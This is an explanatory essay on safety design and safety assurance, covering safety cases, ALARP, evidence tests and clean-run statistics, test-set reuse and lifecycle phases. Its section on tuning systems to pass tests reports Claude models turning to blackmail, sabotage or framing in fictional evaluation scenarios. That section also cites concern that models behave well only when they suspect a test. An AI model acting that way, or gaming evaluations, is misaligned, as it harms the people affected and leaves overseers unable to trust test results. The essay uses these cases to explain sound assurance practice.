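# Safety design and safety assurance: reducing harm and showing that it has been reduced

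## Making a system safe and showing that it is safe

*Safety design* means making choices about a system or its operation that directly reduce the likelihood or severity of harm. For example, an engineer might fit a second, independent altitude sensor to an aircraft so that the crew still has a reading if one sensor fails. *Safety assurance* is the work of demonstrating to decision-makers that a system is acceptably safe. A report on how the sensors performed in tests is part of this work. It does not change the aircraft, but it changes what an airline, a regulator or a passenger has good reason to believe about the risk.

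Builders of dangerous systems owe it to the public to make those systems safe and to show that they are safe. According to Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, they must deliver, "in addition to the system itself", assurance that it will do no harm. That assurance depends on the design. As Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, aircraft are safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout development that lowered the chance of injury, not because the aircraft don't crash during tests. Tests, such as those that simulate bird strikes, are one step in the argument that an aircraft is safe.

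### The basic vocabulary

The examples in this table concern an insulin pump. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) works out part of a safety case for this device. The flow limiter is an invented addition.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Injury to people, or damage to property or the environment | A patient loses consciousness from low blood sugar |
| Hazard | A state of the system that can lead to harm | The pump delivers insulin faster than the prescription allows |
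| Risk | The likelihood of a harm combined with its severity | How often such overdoses happen, together with how badly they injure patients |
| Design measure | A feature or operating rule that removes a hazard or reduces its risk | A limiter that stops the flow above a set rate |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains with the design measures in place | Overdoses that still happen because the limiter sometimes fails |
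| Claim | A statement that is true or false and needs support | "The risk of overdose is acceptably low" |
| Evidence | Results of observation, analysis or testing that bear on a claim | Bench-test records for the limiter |
| Safety case | A structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment | The argument that leads from the test records and other results to the claim that the pump is acceptably safe for routine use |

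Some authors define a hazard more broadly. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines it as anything that can cause adverse effects, such as water on a staircase. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* also describes risk as having two parts, the likelihood of an effect and its severity. A likelihood of one in 100,000 a year means little until the reader knows whether the effect is a bruise or a death.

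A safety case needs both evidence and argument. *Introduction to Safety Cases* (Kelly, 2011) states that "Argument without Evidence is unfounded" and "Evidence without Argument is unexplained". Test results alone, however many there are, are therefore not a safety case.

A safety claim also needs a defined scope, because otherwise two reviewers can approve the same sentence and mean different things by it. The top claim in Hawkins's example is that the pump is "adequately safe for routine use". Hawkins uses a design document to identify the pump, the user's guide and treatment guidelines to define routine use, and a separate definition for "adequately safe". *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a paper on the Chinese word that covers both safety and security, argues that claims about systems containing AI should likewise specify what is being claimed, the system boundary, the class of risk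 and the evidence.

### Where safety cases came from

Early safety law often prescribed a particular remedy for a particular accident. In 1862 the beam of a pumping engine broke at Hartley Colliery in England and blocked the only shaft, and 204 miners suffocated. Britain then required at least two shafts or outlets for every seam. Such rules work well against known dangers but, as Rushby argues, do nothing to anticipate new ones. After the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the British nuclear industry began to write safety cases for its designs, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. In 1972 a government committee under Lord Robens argued that those who create risks should be responsible for controlling them, and that regulations should set goals instead of dictating methods. Two years later an explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough killed 28 people, and regulators drafted rules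 that would have required something close to a safety case from hazardous sites. The Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, killing 167 people, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended goal-based safety cases for the offshore industry. According to Kelly, designers under the older prescriptive codes claimed safety by satisfying the regulator's requirements, whereas they now had to produce an adequate argument that their designs were safe. Reportable offshore accidents in Britain fell by more than 75% within a decade, but other things also changed after the disaster, so the effect of safety cases can't be isolated from this figure.

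The box-ticking mentality that the reformers wanted to end seems to have returned in a new form in British nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the safety case return to its original purpose as a document for the dutyholder (the organisation legally responsible for the risk) to use, "not a paper exercise for regulatory approval". The UK government agreed in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), and described current safety cases as excessively detailed compliance tools.

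### As low as reasonably practicable

A claim of acceptable safety needs a test of what is acceptable. Many safety cases, including the one for Hawkins's pump, use the British test that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test's legal basis is *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment. The owner of a risk must weigh it against the sacrifice needed to avert it, in money, time or trouble, and may decline a measure only by showing that the sacrifice is grossly disproportionate to the risk.

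This is stricter than ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which requires a safety measure only if the money value of the risk it removes exceeds its cost. ALARP requires the measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to that value. An owner may therefore have to fit a guard that costs £300,000 even though it averts harm worth only £200,000. HSE sets no fixed multiple for gross disproportion, but the larger the initial risk, the further cost may exceed benefit before the excess counts as gross. In HSE's deliberately extreme examples, spending £1 million to spare five workers bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, while spending the same sum to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people is plainly proportionate.

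Most decisions do not involve such a calculation. Inspectors compare the controls in place with recognised good practice. Where a technology is too new to have its own established good practice, the dutyholder follows whatever existing practice is relevant and then considers what more it could do, with a presumption in favour of doing it. An ALARP claim therefore needs evidence about the measures that the designers rejected as well as the ones they adopted. HSE expects that harm will sometimes occur even where a risk is ALARP.

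Other fields apply other tests. Automotive engineers define safety as "absence of unreasonable risk", the definition that *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) adopts for automated vehicles. Aviation regulators require more severe failures to be less likely. A failure that could prevent continued safe flight and landing must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the operational life of all aeroplanes of one type. In the United States, users of radioactive material have had to keep exposure within dose limits and, below those limits, "as low as reasonably achievable". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now proposes to keep the limits but drop the second requirement, as McDermott (2026) reports in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*. If only the limits applied, a safety case would not need to explain why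 exposure could not be reduced further.

Britain is keeping ALARP but arguing about its meaning. According to the UK government, nuclear regulators' guidance sets a target of 0.02 millisieverts for the public's annual dose from a nuclear site, while the average person receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources. The government says this target leads to costly upgrades without health benefits. It plans to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation and asked an expert panel to clarify the terms for tolerable risk by June 2026. *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that some of the clarifications on risk definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

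ALARP is also hard to apply to the most severe harms. Feakins and colleagues observe that if deploying an AI model carried even a negligible chance of existential catastrophe, the severity term would appear to be infinite, and they suggest that ALARP eases this difficulty. It does so only if someone is willing to put a finite value on the catastrophe, because no finite cost could be grossly disproportionate to an infinite loss.

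### Three roles of safety activity

Between changing a system and vouching for it lies the work of finding out how safe it is. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety*, accordingly give safety activities three main roles:

- **Direct improvement**, which they call "ensurance" and which is safety design in the terms used here. Their example is a design change that adds a diverse means of performing a safety function.
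- **Assessment**, which improves knowledge about safety. A quantitative risk assessment makes nothing safer by itself, but it can show engineers where to direct their effort.
- **Assurance**, which demonstrates safety, often to people who took no part in the design or the assessment.

One activity can fill several of these roles. Rae and Alexander mention trying to prove formally that a design meets its safety requirements. The aim is to demonstrate safety, but the attempt may also expose an ambiguous requirement or a bug, and engineers improve the system by correcting it.

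Kelly's lecture slides illustrate these roles with an aircraft braking example. They use a fault tree, a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. In this tree, a single brake control unit has a failure rate of 1.15 × 10⁻³ per hour, or 5.75 × 10⁻³ over a five-hour flight. That is about 174 times the limit of 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ for losing braking commands through unit faults. If two units fail independently, the chance that both fail on the same flight is (5.75 × 10⁻³)², or about 3.3 × 10⁻⁵, which just meets the limit.

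The calculation so far is assessment. Fitting the second unit is design, and it is the only step that changes what happens on a runway. When the manufacturer shows the tree to a certification authority to support a claim about braking, the tree also serves as assurance. Its value for both assessment and assurance depends on whether the units fail independently. A loss of electrical power to both units would make it invalid to multiply their failure probabilities, so the tree gives that event its own branch.

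Rae and Alexander note that people often use "assessment" and "assurance" interchangeably. Assessment determines how safe something is, and assurance demonstrates that it is safe. Both may involve the same tests, but an assessor wants to know the answer, whatever it is, while someone preparing a demonstration usually has an answer in mind.

### Narrow and wide senses of "assurance"

Rushby, like Rae and Alexander, treats assurance as something that makers supply in addition to the system. Feakins and colleagues at the University of York use the term more widely, for a whole field also known as safety science or systems safety. Its methods include eliminating hazards and reducing risks as well as arguing about them. This wider use makes sense because, if assurance covers the whole life of a system, nobody can treat the safety case as a document to write once the engineering is over.

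From here on, "safety assurance" has only the narrow sense of demonstrating that a system is safe. The wide sense makes it hard to ask whether a given piece of assurance work made anything safer. An organisation could double its spending on "assurance" in the wide sense and put all the new money into documents. *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (Provan, Rae and Dekker, 2019) offers some observational support for this worry. The safety professionals it studied concentrated on administrative, social and demonstrative tasks and found work on physical safety organisationally difficult. Assurance in the narrow sense can still start on the first day of a project and run alongside design until the system is retired.

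### Safe or unsafe, assured or not

Safety and assurance are distinct. A system may or may not be acceptably safe, and its makers may or may not have assured decision-makers that it is, which gives four possible combinations. The goal is a safe system with a safety case that gives decision-makers sound reasons to believe it is safe. The other three combinations go wrong in different ways and need different remedies.

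Suppose that the insulin pump's limiter works well but the manufacturer kept no test records. Patients would face little danger, but a hospital could not tell this pump from a bad one and would be right to refuse it, so patients would lose a useful treatment. Engineers who later revised the software might also remove a feature without knowing that safety depended on it. In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, Rae and Provan (2019) similarly argue that organisations that did no visible safety work could not convince stakeholders that they were doing enough, and could not carry on their core business. The pump lacks evidence of its safety, so a second limiter would add cost without helping the hospital decide.

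Now suppose that the limiter is defective and nobody has shown that it works. The hospital at least has a correct reason to refuse the pump, because the pump has no safety case. Patients come to harm if the manufacturer sells it anyway, or if a regulator treats a lack of reported problems as evidence that it is safe. The manufacturer has to fix the pump before doing any more work on the safety argument.

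A defective pump is most dangerous when its safety case is persuasive. Rae and Alexander use the term *false assurance* for unjustified confidence that a system has met its safety goals. This confidence leads to permission to operate, which exposes more people to the system's faults, and it removes the motive to keep looking for them. The inquiry into the 2006 loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, which Hawkins quotes, found that the aircraft's safety case had "missed the key dangers".

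A dangerous pump can have a safety case that looks exactly like a safe pump's, with the same claims and signatures. Experience with the pump in use may not quickly reveal the difference, because a year without overdoses may be luck, and a single overdose can happen even when the risk really was as low as reasonably practicable. A reviewer can learn more by asking whether each test and analysis in the safety case would have revealed the danger if the pump had been dangerous.

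## How to tell whether an activity reduces risk, measures it or demonstrates safety

Most safety activities can be classified with two tests. An activity passes the *change test* if the risk would be different had nobody done it and everything else stayed the same. It passes the *evidence test* if its result could have been different had the system been dangerous. Fitting a flow limiter to an insulin pump passes the change test, because the overdoses it prevents would occur without it. Measuring the pump's flow passes the evidence test, because the measured flow would be too high if the limiter were defective.

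The change test includes the condition that "nothing else had changed" because engineers often redesign a system after a fault tree exposes a weakness. The redesign reduces the risk; drawing the tree without acting on it would have left the risk the same. An activity that fails the test can still be well worth doing, since without the tree nobody might have thought of the redesign.

The evidence test adapts a question that Rae (2014), in *Safety Cases*, asked a mailing list of safety engineers: if the system lacked the properties it needs, which activities or tests would reveal the problem? Rae phrased it this way because people who set out to show that something is true tend not to search properly for evidence against it. According to Rae and Alexander, regulators typically assume that an activity that demonstrates safety would also have revealed danger. The evidence test checks that assumption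 for one activity at a time.

Neither test distinguishes assessment from assurance, because the same measurement can serve both purposes. An activity that fails the evidence test should not be used for either, though it may still persuade people.

### Eight activities

The table applies both tests to activities from several industries. Fine-tuning here means training an AI model further on examples of the behaviour its developers want. A held-out evaluation tests a system on cases that its developers did not use to build or adjust it. A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system in use and blocks or reports dangerous behaviour.

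| Activity | Would the risk differ without it, all else equal? | Could the result differ if the system were dangerous? |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a second, independent brake control unit | Yes | No, because installing a unit produces no finding about safety |
| Drawing a fault tree | No | Yes, if the analysts look for causes that could disable both units |
| Reviewing code | No, until someone fixes what the reviewers find | Yes, if the reviewers could recognise the flaw |
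| Safety fine-tuning of a model | Yes, if behaviour changes in real use | No, because training can run to completion on a dangerous model |
| Held-out evaluation | No | Yes, if the cases would provoke the dangerous behaviour |
| Runtime monitor | Yes, if an alarm leads to action in time | Yes, if the monitor can recognise the failure |
| Audit | No, until someone acts on it | Only if the auditors examine the system as well as its paperwork |
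| Attempted proof of correctness | No, until someone fixes what it exposes | Yes, for the properties in the specification |

Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, illustrate redundancy with an air-to-air missile in which two differently built software components guard against a premature launch. If the components are diverse enough, the second lowers the rate of premature launches. Testing and analysing either component changes how confident people can be in it, but not the rate of premature launches. They observe that most arguments about software safety concern how well people know whether the software is good, rather than how good it is.

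A runtime monitor can pass both tests, so a safety case should keep its two contributions apart. Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, a proposed method for evaluating AI systems, breaks the expected loss from a failure into three factors:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

A monitor usually reduces risk by stopping errors before they cause harm. If a system makes a dangerous error in 1 of 1,000 uses and the monitor stops 90% of those errors, harm occurs in 1 of 10,000 uses, even though the system errs as often as before. To justify the 90% figure, testers have to provoke failures and compare the outcomes with the monitor on and off, because ordinary operation seldom produces enough failures. A lack of alarms is weak evidence of safety by itself, since it can mean either that the system is safe or that the monitor can't detect the danger. A monitor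 also doesn't reduce risk if nobody reads its alarms.

Audits vary even more in how much they reveal about safety. An auditor who only checks that each test has a signed record will reach the same verdict on a safe system and a dangerous one if both have complete records. An auditor who reruns a sample of the tests might detect the difference. Staff who expect an audit may also do maintenance they would otherwise have skipped. Under the change test, the maintenance is what reduces the risk, but a manager deciding whether to pay for audits should count this effect too.

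### A proof attempt that found a bug

Mixed cases are easier to handle when split into steps. In 2013 a group including the computer scientists de Gouw and de Boer tried to prove that TimSort, the default sorting algorithm in Python, Java and Android, was correct. TimSort finds stretches of a list that are already in order and stores their lengths. It then merges stretches so that each stored length exceeds the sum of the next two. Under this rule the lengths grow so quickly that a small array can hold them all, even for a huge list.

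The program enforced the rule only on the last three lengths. The attempted proof showed that an earlier length could still break the rule, and the researchers then built an input that overflowed the array and crashed the program. They changed the algorithm to check the last four lengths, and proved the corrected version with a verification tool in more than two million inference steps.

The failed proof was assessment, and it did not change how likely any phone or server was to crash. The risk fell when maintainers changed their code. The later proof is evidence about the corrected version and can serve as assurance for software that uses it. Python's maintainers quickly adopted the correction, whereas Java's kept the old check and adjusted some constants to prevent the crash. The proof therefore supports a claim about Python's repair much more directly than one about Java's.

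Analyses do not always lead to such corrections. Rae had seen many quantitative risk analyses of finished or nearly finished designs, but they had exposed an unsafe design and led to its correction only when somebody reviewed the analysis, not during the analysis itself. This is one engineer's experience, but it is a reason for a safety case to record what changed after each analysis.

### Process evidence and product evidence

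Rae also remarked that most safety activities aim to get the design right, not to produce evidence. White (2014), in the same *Safety Cases* discussion, objected that getting a design right takes work, and that this work produces evidence. Rae replied that "done" and "claimed" are different. Much of the work that makes a design safe is only indirect evidence of its safety, because it shows that the engineers tried hard but doesn't show that they succeeded.

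*Process evidence* shows that people did the work properly, for example that qualified reviewers read all the code. *Product evidence* shows that the system has the required property, for example by measuring how quickly the limiter cuts the flow. White is right that design work leaves records, but they are mostly process evidence. A team that worked carefully from a mistaken assumption would leave very similar records.

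Software standards have relied heavily on process evidence because very low failure rates are hard to measure. The industrial standard IEC 61508 defines four levels of safety integrity and requires a more rigorous development process at higher levels. For a function in continuous use, the highest level corresponds to between one dangerous failure in 100 million hours and one in a billion hours. DO-178B, a standard for aircraft software, also prescribes more rigour for more critical software, but it warns that reaching a given level does not imply any particular failure rate. Habli and colleagues describe a "large inductive gap" between following a good process and achieving a low failure rate. They quote the safety researcher John McDermid, who judged that the evidence did not support the assumption that more demanding processes produced software that failed less often, though he acknowledged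 that this was not conclusive.

Process evidence is still needed to show whether product evidence can be trusted. A test report is weak evidence if the testers ran an old version of the code or never tested half the requirements. Habli and colleagues therefore use product evidence to support the claim about the system, and attach a process argument to each item of that evidence. For a set of tests, the process argument covers whether the testers were competent and independent of the designers, whether their cases covered every safety requirement, and whether they ran the final code on the intended hardware. In its guidance, ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, likewise holds that assessing software takes more than testing the finished code, because the quality of specification, design and coding methods also matters.

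Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, distinguish a claim about "something measured" from a claim about "something useful". For example, a test report can support the measured claim that the tests exercised the code to the required level of coverage. If the safety case uses this result to make the useful claim that the software contains no unreachable code, it has to explain why that follows from the measurement.

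### What a run without failures supports

Suppose a design change cuts a system's failure rate from 1 in 1,000 uses to 1 in 10,000. The risk falls tenfold as soon as the new version enters service, but the engineers have not tested that version, so they cannot yet claim the reduction on the basis of testing.

They now run n independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

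(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 clean trials, the engineers can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than 1 in 1,000, which was already the rate before the change. They need about 30,000 clean trials to support a claim of 1 in 10,000. Solving the equation without the approximations gives 29 trials for a rate of 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100 and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000.

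A system that only just meets its target will probably fail such a demonstration. At a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the chance of 30,000 trials without a failure is only 5%. A system with a tenth of that failure rate would pass about 74% of the time. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) considers a system whose true rate is about half the permitted one, and estimates that rate from a sample in which some trials fail. For a permitted rate of 1 in 10,000, its formula gives about 77,000 trials at 95% confidence, with about four failures expected. The formula is only approximate with so few failures, but it shows that the number of trials needed depends on how much better than its target the system is.

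No feasible amount of testing can show that the most critical software meets its reliability target. Habli and colleagues report that statistical testing before release can generally demonstrate a failure rate between one in 1,000 hours and one in 10,000 hours. The target for aircraft software whose failure could be catastrophic is one in a billion hours, and by one estimate they cite, demonstrating that would take more than 114,000 years of testing. Daniels and Tudor note that IEC 61508 accepts such statistics for software, while DO-178C, the successor to DO-178B, rejects them.

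### How far a result should move a belief

The 3/n bound ignores everything that the engineers knew before the trials. Bayes' rule includes it:

odds after the result = odds before × P(result if safe) / P(result if dangerous)

Suppose the engineers think the change is equally likely to have worked, cutting the rate to 1 in 10,000, or to have done nothing, leaving it at 1 in 1,000. A clean run of 3,000 trials has a probability of about 0.74 at the lower rate and 0.05 at the higher one. The ratio is about 15, so even odds become 15 to 1, or a 94% probability that the change worked. If they had initially put that probability at only 10%, the same run would have raised it to about 62%.

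The 3,000 trials make a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 94% probable, while the earlier bound supported only 1 in 1,000, because this calculation assumes that only two rates are possible. It gives no weight to the possibility that the change halved the failure rate to 1 in 2,000, which would produce a clean run about 22% of the time. A safety case that uses the 94% figure must therefore justify leaving out the rates between those two.

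If a safe system passes a test 99% of the time and a dangerous one passes it 98% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that the system is safe by 0.99/0.98, which raises a 50% belief in its safety to about 50.3%. The pass would sound like strong evidence in a summary that reported only that the system passed a test that safe systems pass 99% of the time. A failure would be more informative, lowering the belief from 50% to 33%, because dangerous systems fail twice as often as safe ones.

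Bloomfield and Rushby make this comparison part of reviewing a safety case. They argue that evidence must discriminate between a claim and its negation, as well as fit the claim. They recommend a measure from the statistician I. J. Good, the logarithm of P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if it is false). With logarithms to base 10, the clean run of 3,000 scores about 1.2 and the 99%-against-98% test about 0.004. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies this way of weighing evidence to part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. Reviewers will seldom know the two probabilities precisely, but estimating the second makes them consider how a dangerous system would have performed. In a later paper, *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby advise assessors to check that the evidence discriminates before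 stating their confidence in the claim as a probability.

More evidence of the same kind adds less and less. In the two-rate example, a second clean run of 3,000 raises the probability from 94% to 99.6%, a much smaller gain than the first run's, because by then another clean run is already likely. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend adding a second kind of evidence that would be surprising if the claim were false, even to someone who already knew about the first. After many successful tests, analyzing the code without running it may add more than further tests, since it can find faults that the test inputs would never trigger.

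Prior knowledge also explains how regulators can certify aircraft without a hundred thousand years of testing. With no other information, a system that has run for n hours without failure has only about an even chance of running for another n. If engineers were already 95% confident that it contained no critical faults, the same record would justify expecting about 10n more hours without a critical failure. Assuring the first few aircraft for their first months also takes less evidence than assuring the whole fleet for its lifetime, and operating experience can support the later claims. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore suggest that around 10,000 hours of testing might be adequate. Process evidence, proofs and design analysis have to justify the initial 95% confidence, and if they are weak, the estimates that depend on it are unreliable.

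### Tuning a system until it passes

Suppose a team runs 3,000 fixed test cases, finds three failures, changes the system and runs the same cases again, and all of them pass. The change may have removed the underlying fault, or it may have only corrected the system's answers to those three inputs. All the cases would pass either way, so the result doesn't favor either explanation. The risk may have fallen a great deal, but the team can't tell that from the second run.

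A newly drawn set of 3,000 cases restores the difference. If the fault still occurs at a rate of 1 in 1,000, the new run has only a 5% chance of showing no failures. Discarding failed runs and drawing new sets until one passes would spoil the evidence again, because a system with the fault would eventually pass by chance. The safety case should report every run and what the team changed between them.

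Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic describe a version of this problem in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026). They tested Claude models in fictional situations where a model could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and one model misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on similar scenarios, with responses that explained the ethical reasons for refusing, cut that rate to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples cut it to about 1%. But training on near-copies of the evaluation did not reduce misconduct on separate, held-out measures. The researchers considered this training risky because it made misalignment harder to detect without substantially reducing it in general.

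The researchers then trained a model on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave advice. This produced the same improvement on the evaluation with 3 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) instead of about 85 million, and better results on a broader assessment of misaligned behaviour. The low score was also better evidence this time because the model had not been trained on near-copies of the test, but it was still imperfect because the researchers had compared many training sets by their scores on the same evaluation. The broader assessment is therefore stronger evidence than the matching score of about 1%.

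Choosing the best of many versions can inflate a score even if nobody trains on the test. Suppose 100 versions of a classifier are each truly right 90% of the time and make independent errors. If a developer tries them all on the same 1,000 cases, the best will probably score above 92%. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that the danger grows when developers use each result to decide what to try next. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, gives theoretical limits on the possible error in the scores. For k versions fixed in advance, the limit grows with the square root of log k, but in the worst case for versions chosen adaptively, it grows with the square root of k. Going from 100 versions to 10,000 multiplies the first limit by about 1.4 and the second by 10. Once there are as many versions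 as test cases, the adaptive limit is too large to guarantee anything useful about the scores.

Reusing a test set has often done less harm in practice than this worst case. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) describes how researchers built fresh versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two image collections on which developers had tested models for years. Models generally scored lower on the new images, but those that did better on the old set also did better on the new one, and there was little or no sign that reuse had caused the drop. A reused test set may therefore still show which of two models is better. But a safety case usually needs the failure rate itself, so a lower score on fresh data matters whatever its cause.

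Fresh test data can be scarce, especially in medicine. *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022) describes procedures for developers who want to update a medical device's software several times but have only one good test set. The procedures set statistical rules for approving successive changes and report coarse results, so that developers learn less about the test data from each attempt. Dwork and colleagues offer another method that limits what each answer reveals about the data, with a mathematical guarantee against overfitting. Either approach lets developers reuse a test set more times, provided that they see it only through the procedure.

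New cases do not help if the system can recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that when bad behaviour disappears after training, the reason is crucial, because the model may have stopped misbehaving altogether or only when it suspects an evaluation. Apollo recommends that training against scheming should work in situations very different from the training examples and hold up whether or not the model realises it is being evaluated. For an evaluation to pass the evidence test, a model that behaves well only under observation must therefore have a real chance of failing the evaluation.

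### The assumptions behind the numbers

The 3/n bound and the clean-run probabilities assume that trials are independent. If 3,000 prompts to an AI model consist of 300 questions, each in ten nearly identical wordings, the model may get all ten wordings of a question right or all ten wrong. A clean run then provides little more evidence than 300 independent trials, so it supports an upper bound on the failure rate of about 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000.

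Test conditions must also resemble the conditions of use. Suppose a driving system completes 3,000 trials without failure, only 30 of them in heavy rain, then enters service in a city where a fifth of its journeys are in heavy rain. Thirty trials without a failure cannot rule out a failure rate of about 10% in heavy rain, which would mean one failure in every 50 journeys overall. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* proposes modelling how often each condition will occur and reweighting the test results to match. Reweighting corrects the share given to heavy rain but adds no trials, so the engineers would still have to test more in those conditions.

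A sample can also leave out the most important cases. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how the US Army Air Force tried to work out where to add armour to its aircraft during the Second World War. Returning planes had 1.73 bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage and 1.11 in the engines. This didn't mean that the fuselage needed armour more, because the sample contained only planes that had survived, and those with heavy engine damage had not come back. A developer who tests a misuse filter only on attacks that an earlier filter caught has the same problem, because the test leaves out the attacks that the earlier filter missed.

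The calculation also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they notice only half, a clean run of 3,000 supports only the claim that the actual failure rate is no higher than 1 in 500. Testers can measure their detection rate by planting known faults, although planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

Finally, the trials must test the system that people will use. Srivastava proposes recording, for each piece of evidence, the exact configuration tested, an expiry date and the components on which the evidence depends. A change to one component would then invalidate only the results that depend on it. Nobody has yet shown that this scheme improves decisions, and engineers may overlook a dependency. But without some record of this kind, a reviewer cannot tell whether 30,000 clean trials were run on the current system or an earlier version.

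## Choosing the lifecycle phase a safety case covers

A safety case, like a test result, applies only to particular versions of a system and particular conditions. Its authors need to set these limits before they begin the argument. One of the limits is the *lifecycle phase*, a stage in the system's life such as development, trial, release, operation, modification or retirement. A hospital might have good reason to try a new insulin pump on 20 closely supervised patients before it has good reason to send anyone home with the same pump.

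Kelly (2003) observes in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* that nobody can argue that a system is safe regardless of context, because almost anything, even a house brick, is dangerous if misused. The scope section of a safety case should therefore state the limits within which the argument holds, what it excludes (sabotage, for instance) and the expected lifetimes of the system and the argument. The system description should identify the system's version and its interfaces with other systems.

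### Setting the boundary

Authors can set the boundary in seven steps:

1. Write down the decision that the case supports and who will make it. "May these ten cars begin a road trial in March?" is a decision. "Is the car safe?" is too vague to be one.
2. Identify the exact version of the system, including hardware, software and any settings that affect safety. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires an identifier for the relevant software. Each vehicle's records must show which software was present at every logged event, such as a collision.
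3. Describe the use: who will operate the system, for what purpose and how much.
4. Describe the environment. Vehicle engineers use the term *operational design domain* for the conditions in which they intend a driving system to work, such as certain roads, weather and times of day.
5. Choose the phase and say when it starts and ends. The end can be a date, a distance or a number of patients. AI developers face this choice too, because a model can cause harm during training or internal use, before anyone releases it.
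6. Name the organisation that must keep each condition in the case true during the phase.
7. List the events that end the case's validity, who will notice each one, and what happens to the system in the meantime. Such events include a move to a new city and an accident of a kind missing from the hazard log, the maintained record of known hazards and the measures against them.

If an answer to steps 2 to 6 will change before the phase ends, the phase is too long for a single case. Applied strictly, this rule would require a new case after every software update, which nobody could manage for a product that changes weekly. Authors can instead specify in advance which changes the case allows and which tests the developers must repeat after each change.

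### A trial with a safety driver

Suppose that a company tests automated cars with a safety driver, who watches the road and takes over when the software makes a dangerous mistake. The software fails once per 10,000 km, and the driver catches 99 of every 100 failures. These figures are invented. The rate of uncaught failures is:

1/10,000 km × 1/100 = 1 per 1,000,000 km

If the company removes the driver, nobody catches any failures, and the rate rises a hundredfold to one per 10,000 km. The software is exactly the same. The claim of one uncaught failure per million kilometres was true of the car and driver together, so the trial's safety case does not carry over to driverless release. The seven steps give different answers for the two phases:

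| | Supervised trial | Driverless release |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The road authority lets ten cars begin a trial | The licensing authority lets 1,000 cars carry paying passengers |
| Version | Software 4.1, with a trained driver in each car | Software 4.1, with nobody at the wheel |
| Use | Carrying company staff | Carrying the public |
| Environment | One city, by day | The same city, day and night |
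| Phase | One year or 500,000 km, whichever comes first | From release to the next major software version |
| Responsible organisation | The developer, which employs the drivers | The taxi operator for the cars, the developer for the software |
| Events that end validity | Drivers miss more than 1 failure in 100 | Failures exceed the approved rate, or the service moves to another city |

The amount of use also changes. Ten cars that each drive 50,000 km a year would have one uncaught failure every two years. A thousand driverless cars with the same annual mileage per car would have 5,000 a year. The failure rate per kilometre and the total distance are both 100 times higher, so there would be 10,000 times as many uncaught failures.

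Although the case does not carry over, some of its evidence can. If the company logs every takeover, a year's trial will record about 50 failures, enough for a usable estimate of how often the software fails on its own. If it logs only collisions, it will learn almost nothing about that rate. Takeovers are an imperfect count of failures because drivers sometimes intervene when the software would have coped, so engineers have to work out, for example by simulation, what would have happened without the driver.

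The company also needs evidence for the figure of 99 in 100. By the calculation used earlier for clean test runs, it would have to see 299 failures, all of them caught, before it could claim with 95% confidence that drivers miss no more than 1 in 100. At one failure per 10,000 km, that takes nearly 3 million km, or six years of this trial. The company could collect the evidence faster by staging failures on a test track, but a driver who expects trouble may react better than one who is six hours into a quiet shift.

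Better software can make this problem worse. Suppose an update cuts the failure rate to one per 100,000 km, but the drivers become less attentive because they have less to do, and catch only 90% of failures. Uncaught failures still occur once per 1,000,000 km, so the trial is no safer than before. The same update would make a driverless service ten times safer.

### Reasons for limiting a case to one phase

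Some hazards change between phases, as in the safety-driver example. In a trial, the driver may take over too late, while in a driverless service, passengers may need help in a stopped car with no staff on board. Other hazards develop slowly. The European Commission requires manufacturers to manage sensor wear and new traffic situations, which a short trial is unlikely to reveal. But many hazards stay the same. Brake failure is dangerous in every phase in which the car moves, so it does not need a new analysis each time. Authors can test a proposed boundary between phases by listing the hazards and controls on both sides. If the lists match, the authors can reuse that part of the argument and need some other reason for a separate case.

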